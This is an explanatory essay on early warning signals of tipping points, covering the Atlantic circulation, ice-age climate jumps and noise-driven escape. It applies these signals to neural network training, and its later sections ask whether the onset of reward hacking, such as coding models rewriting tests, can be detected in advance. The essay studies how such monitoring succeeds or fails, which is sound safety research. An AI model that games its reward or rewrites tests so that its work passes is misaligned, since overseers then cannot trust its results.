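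The speed of climate change is another problem. In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, signals from a single time series were useful only if the system's response took at most a tenth as long as the change in its conditions. They estimate that the Atlantic circulation's response takes 0.3 to 6 times as long as the change. Fast change can also cause rate-induced tipping. In a simple Atlantic model of this kind of tipping in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the usual signals tended to flag runs that did not tip.

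The estimated date also assumes that the bifurcation is a fold. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that in several simple models the circulation loses stability through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which an unstable cycle shrinks onto the stable state. The recovery rate then falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the bifurcation, rather than to the square root of that distance, as it does near a fold. If the recovery rate has halved over 100 years of steady change, a fold would be about 33 years away, but a subcritical Hopf bifurcation would be 100 years away. The Atlantic circulation may also shut down in stages, with sinking stopping in one region before another.

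The claim about timing has held up worst. In 2024, Boers himself co-wrote a paper whose title states that uncertainties are "too large to predict tipping times" from historical data. However, these signals are not the only reason for concern about a collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues accept that the complex models, which tip less often than simple ones, may be too stable, and they consider urgent climate action necessary whether or not a tipping point is imminent.

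### Falling resilience, not a date

Rietkerk and colleagues also describe a common error in reading the signals. Even if a signal nearly always appears before tipping, tipping need not be likely once the signal has appeared. A car alarm is a familiar example: it will probably go off during a burglary, but a passing truck is a more common cause. They propose the calculation

odds of tipping after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio,

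where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if a tipping point is approaching, divided by its probability if none is.

They illustrate this with their Atlantic model and an upward trend of Kendall's tau = 0.3, which would be significant by standard tests. That trend was about five times as likely in the version without a tipping point, a likelihood ratio of 0.191. If tipping was initially judged half as likely as not tipping, the odds fall to 0.5 × 0.191 = 0.0955, a probability of 8.7%. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a significant rise can be evidence against tipping. In the bee study, the alarm based on 20-minute data sounded in every hive, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it should not have changed anyone's estimate.

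Recent reviews therefore claim less. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends treating the signals as probabilistic evidence that resilience is changing, not as predictions of imminent collapse. It calls the signals necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition. "Necessary" seems too strong, because the paper also describes systems that recover faster before a transition, so their variance and autocorrelation fall.

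Global Tipping Points (2023) requires theory, models or past events to show that a system can tip. Even then, the system may have several states to tip into. In Lohmann's example, simulations of the Greenland ice sheet include stable states in which only the northern or only the southern part has collapsed, and slowing down alone would not show which state comes next.

Signals designed for a particular system may do better. Researchers have proposed monitoring how much fresh water the Atlantic circulation carries across the ocean's southern boundary, a measure that comes from the physics of one simulated collapse. In *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that jumps between two states with the seasons. The timing of its jumps within the cycle was a better warning of a breakdown than variance or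 autocorrelation. Such signals still need testing on systems that don't tip, and Rietkerk and colleagues ask for that test of the freshwater measure.

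## Does neural network training meet the conditions these signals need?

A training run is easier to study than a lake or an ocean because engineers can record the weights at every step and repeat the run with the same settings. These records help only if the signals still measure how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. For the signals to do so, the system must be near a stable state, conditions must change slowly, the noise must be small and steady, and the measured variable must include the direction in which recovery is weakening. A simple model of training meets all four conditions, but real training often doesn't.

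### One direction of the loss

Take a single direction in the space of weights, and let w be the distance from a minimum of the loss. Near the minimum the loss is roughly hw²/2, where h is the curvature, so the gradient is hw. A random batch of data gives this gradient plus an error ξ with mean zero and standard deviation s. One step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η therefore turns w into

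w′ = (1 − ηh)w + ηξ.

(The sign of ξ makes no difference.) This is the equation used to derive the warning signals, but in discrete steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses the continuous version to describe training around a deep local minimum. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) solves the discrete version exactly.

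The lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − ηh, the share of the old deviation that survives a step. The variance v settles where v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²s², which gives

v = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)).

Liu and colleagues checked the variance formula against 10,000 simulated runs for each learning rate, and it fitted well even where the continuous version failed. With s = 1, the two formulas give:

| Learning rate η | Curvature h | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
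|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 19 | −0.9 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The first three rows show critical slowing down. As the direction flattens, both signals rise, as they do in a lake. So gradient descent itself doesn't rule these signals out. The last two rows show how the signals can mislead.

### Instability from too much curvature

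At h = 19, each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. Successive values of w therefore alternate in sign, and their autocorrelation is −0.9. Once h exceeds 2/η = 20, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started, and w diverges.

A direction can therefore lose stability in two ways. Its autocorrelation approaches 1 as its curvature falls to zero, and −1 as its curvature rises to 2/η. The variance grows without limit in both cases, but a test that requires variance and autocorrelation to rise together would miss the second case.

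Sparse logging can hide the difference. If an engineer records w only every tenth step, the autocorrelation between records is (1 − ηh)¹⁰, which is 0.35 for both h = 1 and h = 19. The variances are also equal, so the two directions look the same in the log.

Networks do train close to this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature of the loss hovers at or just above 2/η. The curvature usually climbs before that, although *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it climbs only if it starts below the level at which it later settles. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling over the long run. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that with random batches, the curvature of the full loss stays below 2/η, and a related measure taken on individual batches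 settles at 2/η instead. Training near an instability is therefore normal, and a detector that reacted to it would give false alarms in healthy runs.

Crossing the limit may cause some loss spikes, which are sudden, temporary jumps in the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how this happens in a model with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The minima form a curved valley, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². Far out along the valley, this curvature exceeds 2/η, so the weights swing back and forth across the valley, farther each time. It is not known whether the spikes in large runs have the same cause. Either way, they are hard to anticipate. In training runs of language models with up to 375 billion parameters, *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that the size of the gradient gave little warning of them.

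### False alarms from the learning rate

The last row of the table has the same curvature as the second row, 1, but a learning rate ten times lower. The autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to 0.99 although the landscape hasn't changed. Training schedules commonly lower the learning rate during a run, so autocorrelation measured per step would tend to rise whether or not a transition was coming.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule requires both signals to rise, so it rejects this false alarm, in which the variance falls from 0.053 to 0.005. It would also reject an alarm during warm-up, the opening phase in which many schedules raise the learning rate, because the variance then rises while the autocorrelation falls.

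A more direct fix is to measure training time as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (Hertz and Tyrcha, 2025) uses this measure, called "proper time". One unit is 10 steps at η = 0.1 and 100 steps at η = 0.01. At a lag of one unit, the autocorrelation in the example is 0.35 at the higher rate and 0.37 at the lower one, so most of the false rise disappears.

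Lead times need the same correction for learning rate. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), small models took about 1,700 steps to grok at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 115,000 at 0.00001. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 1.7 and 1.15, which are much closer together. A lead time of 1,000 steps is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate.

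### Plateaus that are not stable states

When a loss curve is flat, the weights are often moving slowly near a saddle point rather than at rest. The gradient is zero at a saddle, as at a minimum, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The weights settle in the directions where it rises and move away in the directions where it falls, very slowly at first.

In the one-direction model, a saddle corresponds to a negative h. With h = −0.1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1.01. Without noise, a deviation of 0.001 takes about 700 steps to reach 1, and a deviation of one millionth takes about 1,400. The curvature stays the same throughout. The plateau ends because the deviation has grown large, so there is no gradual loss of stability for the signals to detect.

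Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that saddles should be abundant in systems with many variables. As a first approximation, suppose that each direction is stable with probability q, independently of the others. A resting point with N directions is then fully stable with probability q^N. For q = 0.5 and N = 20 that is about one in a million, and nearly all the other resting points are saddles. (The directions of a trained network are certainly not independent, so this explains why saddles are common without estimating how common they are.)

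Noise normally pushes a system off a saddle quickly, but Kuehn and colleagues point out that it may have no effect in the unstable direction. They give the example of a disease that is absent from a population, where ordinary fluctuations in health can't start an epidemic until someone brings in the pathogen. They conclude that nobody can detect an escape far in advance. One can detect it only once it has begun, when the logarithm of the distance travelled starts to rise in a straight line. In their two-variable example, the slope of that line gave growth rates of 0.51 and 0.57, against a true value of 0.5. This could still be useful if the early part of the escape lasts long enough to act in.

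Simplified networks behave like this. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, as moving from saddle to saddle during training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a toy model of grokking. The network fits its training data quickly, then drifts slowly towards the solution that also works on unseen data. The useful feature grows along a roughly logistic curve, which looks flat at first and then steep, even though no stable state has disappeared.

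The weights may keep moving even after the loss has levelled off. In *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kühn and Rosenow (2023) trained a small image classifier until it labelled all its training images correctly, then recorded another 20,000 steps. The weights were still drifting steadily, so Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract the drift before calculating variances. They warn that the drift changes over longer periods. Such a drift could cause a false alarm if left in the data.

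### Is anything changing slowly?

An ordinary training run has no obvious control parameter. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests that training time and regularisation strength can both act as one. Regularisation strength is easier to test because an experimenter can set it directly.

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a penalty on large weights. They raised the penalty's strength in small increments and retrained the network to convergence each time, starting from the previous weights. The error jumped at five main points, and at each jump the network lost its ability to recognise particular digits. Just before the one transition they examined in detail, a direction of negative curvature appeared. So networks can have thresholds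 in a control parameter, here the penalty's strength. In an ordinary training run, however, the penalty usually stays fixed and the network has not converged.

Hertz and Tyrcha report critical slowing down in networks closer to those used in practice, though still small. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. A network can fit its training data only if it is wide enough, and the minimum width is called the interpolation threshold. As the width w approached a critical value w_c from above, the time needed to reach a given low loss grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c). For the lowest target loss, w_c was about 110 units per layer with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. They found the same pattern in two-layer networks trained on a different set of chorales.

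As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, though, each point is a separate training run, and no network's width changes during training. Also, the time that diverges is the time needed to learn rather than the time needed to recover from a small disturbance. The result makes it more plausible that learning has critical points, but it doesn't show that a single run slows down as it approaches one.

A second finding of the same study suggests that runs can slow down for other reasons. Hertz and Tyrcha saved two-layer networks at several points in training and measured how far the weights moved afterwards, correcting for changes in the gradient noise. The weights moved more slowly in networks that had trained for longer. This ageing appeared at widths of 30, 68 and 90, which are below, near and above the threshold, although in the wider networks it no longer held once learning was nearly complete.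 Age made no difference over short intervals, so ageing should affect signals measured over long lags more than the correlation between neighbouring steps.

Reinforcement learning runs may also be too short to measure these signals. In the one-direction model, recovery takes about 1/(ηh) steps, which is 100 steps in the third row of the table. The latest onset of reward hacking in Wang and colleagues' runs was at step 478, after fewer than five recovery times. A usable estimate of variance or autocorrelation needs many more. Both could be measured in directions that recover within a few steps, but those directions are the furthest from losing stability.

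### Noise that depends on the landscape

The table assumes that the gradient noise s stays at 1 while the curvature changes. Near a minimum, however, the variance of minibatch noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. Liu and colleagues call this approximation somewhat crude, but it is common and easy to put into the formula. If s² = h, the variance becomes

v = η/(2 − ηh).

For h = 10, 1 and 0.1 this gives 0.10, 0.053 and 0.050. The variance halves as the direction flattens, instead of growing fiftyfold, while the autocorrelation still rises from 0 to 0.99. An analyst who required both signals to rise would dismiss a real loss of stability. Ditlevsen and Johnsen considered this compensation between noise and recovery rate implausible fine-tuning in the climate, but in training it follows from how the noise arises.

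Measurements in trained networks show even less sign of the expected rise in variance. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) found that the weights of a small digit classifier varied less in flatter directions, where the loss valley is wider. A direction in which the valley was twice as wide had roughly one sixteenth of the variance.

Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of this relation to the method of analysis, which picked directions from a limited stretch of the weights' path. They instead chose 5,000 directions using the curvature of the loss. The variance was about the same across the directions with higher curvature, as the formula with s² = h predicts, but roughly proportional to the curvature across the flatter ones.

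They trace the fall to the use of epochs, passes through the data in which each example appears exactly once. Over a whole epoch, the errors of the batches cancel out, so later batches undo the kicks from earlier ones. Without this cancellation, the kicks would accumulate in a slow direction and make its variance large. The cancellation also limits how long fluctuations can last, to between six and seven epochs in this network. In directions flat enough to reach that limit, further flattening lowers the variance and leaves the autocorrelation almost unchanged.

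Both studies compare many directions at a single moment, so they don't directly show what happens when one direction flattens during a run. The effect of epochs should also be weaker in reinforcement learning, where the model writes fresh rollouts at every step.

Reinforcement learning has its own sources of changing noise. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update, because none of them scores above or below the group's mean. The noise therefore depends on how often the model succeeds, which changes during training. Noise also changed in Hertz and Tyrcha's supervised runs, where it tended to grow and then level off.

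### Adam and momentum

Most large networks train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This makes autocorrelation depend on the strength of the noise, so it loses one of its main advantages as a warning signal.

When noise makes up most of the gradient, Adam's effective learning rate is about η/s. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, raising s from 1 to 10 lowers the effective rate from about 0.1 to 0.01. The autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the variance from about 0.05 to 0.5. These values nearly match the second and third rows of the table, where the direction actually flattened. A joint rise at a fixed learning rate therefore rules out stronger noise as the explanation under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. Using proper time based on the scheduled learning rate wouldn't help, because the schedule hasn't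 changed.

Adam can also hide a real change in curvature. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified Adam without momentum, in which the noise shrinks along with the gradient. The variance of the weights then doesn't depend on the curvature. Under the same assumptions the autocorrelation doesn't either, so the loss could flatten along a direction without affecting either signal. Real Adam probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

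Momentum, which most optimisers also use, carries over part of each step into the next. If that part is 0.9, a disturbed weight swings back and forth around its minimum. At η = 0.1, the swings shrink by about 5% per step for nearly any curvature above 0.03. Flattening a direction from h = 10 to h = 0.1 makes each swing longer and raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.47 to 0.995, but the swings don't die out more slowly, so the autocorrelation no longer measures how fast disturbances disappear.

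### Stable directions can mask the signals

A network has a huge number of directions, and perhaps only one of them is losing stability. In September 2026, the two researchers who had estimated a date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation published an analysis of this problem. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a system that approaches a fold in one direction while its other directions stay stable. The measured variable is a mixture of the two, so its variance is

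variance from the weakening direction + constant variance from the stable ones.

The first part still grows without limit at the bifurcation, so a signal eventually appears, but it may appear very late. Suppose an alarm sounds when the total variance has risen by half. Since variance near a fold grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance in the control parameter, the distance left at the alarm depends on how much of the variance came from the weakening direction at the start:

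| Initial share of variance from the weakening direction | Distance remaining when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.04% |

If the critical direction contributed only 1% of the initial variance, noise would almost certainly have tipped the system before the alarm. Masking by the stable directions also makes the bifurcation look further away than it is. Suppose the critical direction contributed half of the initial variance and total variance then rose by 50%. An analyst who ignored the stable directions would conclude that 44% of the distance to the bifurcation remained, when the true figure is 25%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping.

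The calculation assumes a fold and stable directions that don't change, so it is a best case for training, where the other directions are changing too. It also shows that the choice of variable matters more than any refinement of the statistics. The training loss is a poor variable to track, though it is the obvious choice, because it hardly changes along a flat direction. In the one-direction model, fluctuations raise the average loss by h/2 times the variance of w. With constant noise, this increase is 0.05 at h = 10, 0.026 at h = 1 and 0.025 at h = 0.1. The variance of w grows fiftyfold as h falls from 10 to 0.1, but its effect on the loss halves.

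A measure designed for the network's internal state can do better. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), an image network was trained normally and then switched to very small batches. After 25 batches, a measure of its internal representations clearly separated this run from a healthy one, while the difference in loss was still within the noise between batches. But this early separation was followed by an improvement in how well the network grouped images, so the measure detected a change without showing that anything had gone wrong.

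Monitoring more variables does not necessarily improve the warning. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2022) simulated networks of connected elements that tip in several stages. Small sets of elements could give as good a warning as the full set, or a better one, but the best set depended on the direction of tipping and the stage the system had reached. Engineers could choose variables for a familiar exploit by studying earlier runs in which it took over, but for a new exploit they would have to guess which variables to monitor.

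## Why do jumps caused by noise come without warning?

Choosing the right variable helps only if the system is losing stability. When noise alone drives a system out of a stable state, the recovery rate can stay the same until the jump, so variance and autocorrelation need not rise beforehand.

### Escape over a barrier

In the picture of a ball in a valley, the ball has to cross a hill to reach the next valley. The height of that hill above the valley floor is the barrier, ΔV. (For a system that changes at rate f(x), the height V satisfies f = −dV/dx, so without noise the state always moves downhill.) Random kicks mostly cancel out, and the slope pulls the ball back between them, so it crosses only when unusually many kicks happen to push the same way.

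Kramers' formula gives the average wait when the noise is weak. In the one-dimensional form reviewed by Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, it is

mean wait ≈ 2π/√(λλ′) × exp(2ΔV/σ²),

where λ is the recovery rate at the bottom of the valley, λ′ is the rate at which small deviations grow at the top of the hill, and σ is the noise strength.

In the fold equation dx/dt = μ − x² with μ held at 0.04, λ and λ′ are both 0.4, and the barrier is (4/3)μ^(3/2), or about 0.0107. With σ = 0.08, the exponential factor is 28 and the factor in front of it is 15.7, so the mean wait is about 440 time units. The formula is approximate, and the exact mean is about a tenth longer. The lag-1 autocorrelation stays near exp(−0.4) = 0.67 throughout the wait because λ doesn't change.

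Changing only the noise strength gives:

| Noise strength σ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.008 | 440 |
| 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.0045 | 5,900 |
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 9.7 million |

The system in the first row will probably jump soon, and the one in the last row is safe for almost any practical purpose, but both have the same autocorrelation.

Berglund also cites a proof that, for weak noise, the waits before a jump follow an exponential distribution. This means the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the system has already lasted. In the example, it is still 440 time units after 1,000 have passed. A tenth of runs jump within 46 time units, and another tenth last longer than 1,000. Someone who knew μ and σ could forecast that about 20% of the surviving runs will jump in the next 100 time units, but not which ones.

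### Abrupt warmings in the last ice age

The standard empirical example is the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, in which the climate of the last glacial period repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a warmer one. Ditlevsen and Johnsen searched a detailed Greenland ice core record for warnings before these jumps.

They first simulated a system with two valleys. In one run, with σ = 0.1, they moved the control parameter steadily towards a fold over 900 time units. The system jumped shortly before the fold, and variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand. In the other run, they kept the valleys fixed, raised σ to 0.25 and waited for a jump. Kramers' formula gives an average wait of about 13,000 time units for these settings. Neither variance nor autocorrelation rose in the 900 time units before that jump.

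The ice core resembled the second run. Ditlevsen and Johnsen lined up the records of 17 events (a figure caption in their paper says 25) and found no significant rise in both signals before any of them. The waits between events also fit an exponential distribution, as Kramers' theory predicts. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that noise caused the jumps and that early detection of future ones "might be wishful thinking".

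The waiting times are useful as a second line of evidence because the missing signals alone can't exclude a bifurcation. In the paper's simulations, the uncertainty was much wider for autocorrelation than for variance, so a modest rise in autocorrelation could go unnoticed. Ditlevsen's later work on masking also weakens the inference, since it shows that stable directions can hide a signal until very late. The phrase in the paper's abstract is "strongly suggests", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

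### Warnings that appear only in hindsight

Ancient climate records usually attract attention because they contain a dramatic change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that selecting records this way can make chance fluctuations look like warnings. They simulated a population that could collapse if it fell below a threshold, kept its conditions constant, and selected the runs in which it collapsed by chance. In these runs, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapse, although the population had not become less stable.

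Even if a rise in a warning signal is common among systems that collapsed, a system that shows the rise need not be likely to collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues describe the error of assuming otherwise, which is known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy.

In a 2013 reply, J. M. Drake argued that if variance and autocorrelation tend to rise before chance-driven jumps, then perhaps they can forecast such jumps after all. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with large deviation theory, the mathematics of rare, large fluctuations.

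They repeated the analysis on runs selected for having made a large excursion, whether or not a collapse followed. They also applied it to a system with only one stable state, so it could not tip. There they selected runs that reached −4, where typical fluctuations had a standard deviation of about 1.1. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in both systems, so the rise comes from the excursion itself.

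The wait for a large excursion from the stable state grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the excursion itself is quick. It most likely follows the path of a normal recovery in reverse, so it takes about as long as a recovery. Along this path, successive steps mostly point the same way, which raises the autocorrelation, and the growing distance from the stable state raises the variance.

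In the fold example, the climb from an ordinary fluctuation to near the top of the hill takes about 6 time units, while the mean wait for a jump is 440. An alarm that went off during the climb would still be unreliable. One of Berglund's formulas gives a system that is halfway to the unstable state only about a 6% chance of crossing before it returns to the valley floor. Drake's proposal could therefore give a brief warning at best, and most alarms raised early enough to be useful would be false.

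### Does a discontinuous jump rule out a warning?

People discussing neural networks sometimes use a simpler rule, borrowed from physics, that second-order transitions give warning and first-order ones don't. A transition is first-order if the system's state changes discontinuously, as when water boils. It is second-order if the state changes continuously but the system's response to disturbances grows without bound, as when a heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism.

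The argument is that recovery slows at a second-order transition because the valley floor flattens until its curvature is zero. At a first-order transition, there are two valleys, and the system moves to the other one when that one becomes deeper. Both valleys can be steeply curved at that moment, so recovery doesn't have to slow.

The second half assumes that the system moves as soon as the other valley is deeper. Ditlevsen and Johnsen's first simulation is a counterexample. It began with two equally deep valleys, where the jump should happen under the rule. But with σ = 0.1, the mean wait for a crossing at that point was around 10²² time units, so the system stayed where it was while its valley flattened. Both signals rose before it jumped discontinuously. In their second simulation, stronger noise carried the system between the same two valleys without warning.

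Whether a warning appears therefore depends on whether noise can push the system into another state before its current one becomes less stable, not on whether the change is continuous. In a similar classification, Proverbio and colleagues associate slowing down with most bifurcations, whether the resulting change is smooth or abrupt, but not with jumps caused by noise alone.

### When something does change beforehand

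Noise and a loss of resilience often act together. Global Tipping Points calls noise-induced tipping "generally unpredictable", but adds that noise is more likely to tip a system that is already losing resilience. The risk can rise much faster than the usual warning signals. In the fold example with σ = 0.08, lowering μ from 0.09 to 0.04 raises the autocorrelation only from 0.55 to 0.67, but cuts the mean wait before a jump from about 800,000 time units to 440.

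Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, treat recovery and escape as separate quantities for this reason. Near a fold, the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance, but the barrier falls as that distance to the power 3/2. At a quarter of the distance, recovery is half as fast and the barrier only an eighth as high. They express the risk over a period T as

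probability of a jump ≈ 1 − exp(−total of the escape rate over T).

This kind of forecast is useful, but it requires an estimate of the barrier, which variance and autocorrelation don't provide by themselves. Both can also rise when no recovery rate changes. In Chekroun and Lucarini's two-variable example, disturbances in one variable temporarily amplify the other. Variance rose a thousandfold and lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997.

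Escape can also become more likely while the usual signals fall. If a valley becomes narrower but keeps its depth, its sides get steeper, so the system recovers faster but has a shorter distance to travel to escape. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) prove in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* that narrowing a valley by a factor of k has the same effect on escape as speeding up time by a factor of k². Halving the width in the fold example would cut the mean wait from 440 to 110 and lower the autocorrelation from 0.67 to 0.20.

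Titus and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of a population whose territory shrinks. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, yet every population had collapsed by time 871. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would have concluded that these populations were becoming safer. But falling variance and autocorrelation are no more reliable as a general alarm than rising ones, because they also occur when a valley narrows while getting deeper, in which case the risk may fall.

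A third possibility is that the noise gets stronger. In the table above, raising σ from 0.04 to 0.08 quadruples the variance and cuts the mean wait from millions of time units to hundreds, but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Ditlevsen and Johnsen's paper *Tipping points* describes this case, but under their rule that variance and autocorrelation must both rise, the rise in variance would be dismissed, even though it is the only warning available. Something similar may happen in markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before financial crashes without any slowing down. In its simulations, constant strong noise gave no consistent warning, and the paper predicts none before a single large shock.

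Under strong noise, a system may also flicker, jumping back and forth between two states before it settles in one. *Flickering as an early warning signal* points out that such systems can shift far from any bifurcation, so signals based on slowing down are likely to fail. Visits to the other state could show that it exists and is within reach. They can warn only of a lasting shift, however, because the first visit comes without warning, and in the case of reward hacking that visit would already be a hack.

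Many first-order transitions in physics start in a similar way, by nucleation. A small seed of the new state, such as an ice crystal in supercooled water, forms by chance. It usually shrinks if it is below a critical size and usually grows if it is above that size. Spotting a seed gives some notice before the new state spreads, but doesn't predict when a seed will form. In training, the nearest equivalent might be an exploit that so far works on only a few prompts, or a group of examples whose losses begin to move together, and either would be a sign that the change has already begun.

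### Does training contain anything like this?

Random batches add noise to training, so the most natural candidate for a jump caused by noise is a move of the weights from one minimum of the loss to another. Sudden changes such as grokking, or a policy's switch from honest work to an exploit, could in principle also be jumps of this kind. There is little evidence for this, and two simple checks count against it.

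Changing the learning rate can help test whether a jump is a noise-driven escape over a barrier. In the one-direction model of gradient descent, with learning rate η and gradient noise s, the noise strength σ² is ηs² when time is measured as the sum of the learning rates. Dividing η by 100 should therefore multiply the exponent in Kramers' formula by 100, which would make the wait enormously longer if there were a real barrier. But in the grokking experiments described earlier, the wait in these units became slightly shorter when the learning rate was divided by 100. The experiments covered only small models at a handful of settings, but their timing doesn't look like escape over a fixed barrier.

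The other check is how much the timing varies. If the wait for reward hacking were memoryless, the median onset of five runs would typically differ from the median of the next five by well over 50%. Deng and colleagues found an average error of 23.5%. This comparison is rough, because they counted runs that never hacked as having their onset at the last step, which can make medians look more alike. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the pattern in Wu and Tang's coding models, which retreated from rewriting the tests and later returned to it. This might look like flickering, but it recurred across five random seeds.

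Kramers' formula also assumes a fixed landscape and noise of constant strength. Batch noise changes with the weights, and in reinforcement learning the data change with the policy, so it isn't clear that a run has a barrier with a definite height. Berglund describes a more general theory that replaces the height with a measure of how improbable the most likely escape path is, but the theory still requires a known rule for how the system moves.

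Even memoryless onset times wouldn't show that noise had pushed the weights over a barrier. A model that samples an exploit with a small, constant probability would produce the same distribution of waiting times before the exploit first appears, even without a barrier.

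## Is the start of reward hacking a bifurcation or a discovery?

A policy can begin to hack because an exploit that used to reduce its reward starts to increase it. This makes honest behaviour unstable, and variance and autocorrelation might rise beforehand. Hacking can also begin when the policy first samples an exploit that would have earned more reward all along, in which case honest behaviour was never stable.

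A small model makes the difference precise. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than fitted to a real run.

### A model of a single exploit

Let p be the share of rollouts that use a certain exploit. It changes at the rate

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p) + m,

with time measured in training steps. Here s is the exploit's reinforcement advantage per step. It is positive if the exploit earns more than the policy's other behaviour, and negative if it earns less. The other number, m, is the rate at which exploration produces the exploit whatever it earns, for instance as a side effect of learning something else.

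The term s·p(1 − p) comes from the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to its current share and to the gap between its reward and the average reward. If the exploit earns s more than everything else, the gap is s(1 − p), because the average includes a share p of exploits. Without m, the log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore change by exactly s per step.

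Real updates follow this equation only loosely. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary policy gradient contains an extra factor equal to the behaviour's own probability, so rare behaviours grow more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds the same mismatch and notes that a variant called natural gradient ascent removes it.

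### An exploit that begins to pay

Suppose s starts at −0.05 and rises slowly through zero. While s is negative, p rests near m/|s|, where reinforcement removes the exploit as fast as exploration adds it. A small disturbance dies away at the rate |s|. Moving s from −0.05 to −0.005 therefore raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from exp(−0.05) = 0.951 to exp(−0.005) = 0.995. This is ordinary critical slowing down before a bifurcation. (With m fixed, the resting state actually disappears at s = −4m, slightly below zero, so these formulas need |s| to be well above 4m.)

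*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law for GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. It defines J as the probability that the grader rewards a good solution minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. The share of bad solutions shrinks if J is positive and grows if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted. But like Pan and colleagues' comparison of network sizes, this experiment compares runs with different settings. It doesn't show J drifting through zero in one run, although Rad and colleagues note that the grader's error rates may drift in practice.

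Their law also makes the warning harder to see, because the additional factor that Hennes and colleagues describe makes a small share p shrink in proportion to p² instead of p. With m = 10⁻⁶, lowering the coefficient of p² from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the autocorrelation only from 0.9996 to 0.9999. Even at the initial coefficient of 0.05, recovery takes more than 2,000 steps, which is longer than many runs.

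Even under the simpler equation, the exploit may be too rare to measure. Suppose each step has 1,024 rollouts and s is −0.05. If m is 10⁻³, the exploit appears about 20 times a step, which is often enough to track. If m is 10⁻⁶, it appears about once every 50 steps, so a window of 500 steps would contain about ten occurrences, too few to estimate an autocorrelation.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with new diseases. Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, model a disease that enters a population from outside but can't yet sustain itself there, because each case causes fewer than one further case on average. The expected number of infected people has the same form as m/|s|. In their model, autocorrelation and variance rise as the disease approaches the point where it can spread by itself. However, they replace the usual theory of slowing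 down with an exact model of individual infections, because case numbers are small whole numbers and don't fluctuate like a continuous quantity. They check this model against simulations averaged over 4,000 weeks of unchanging conditions, whereas a training run has a few hundred steps, during which almost everything changes.

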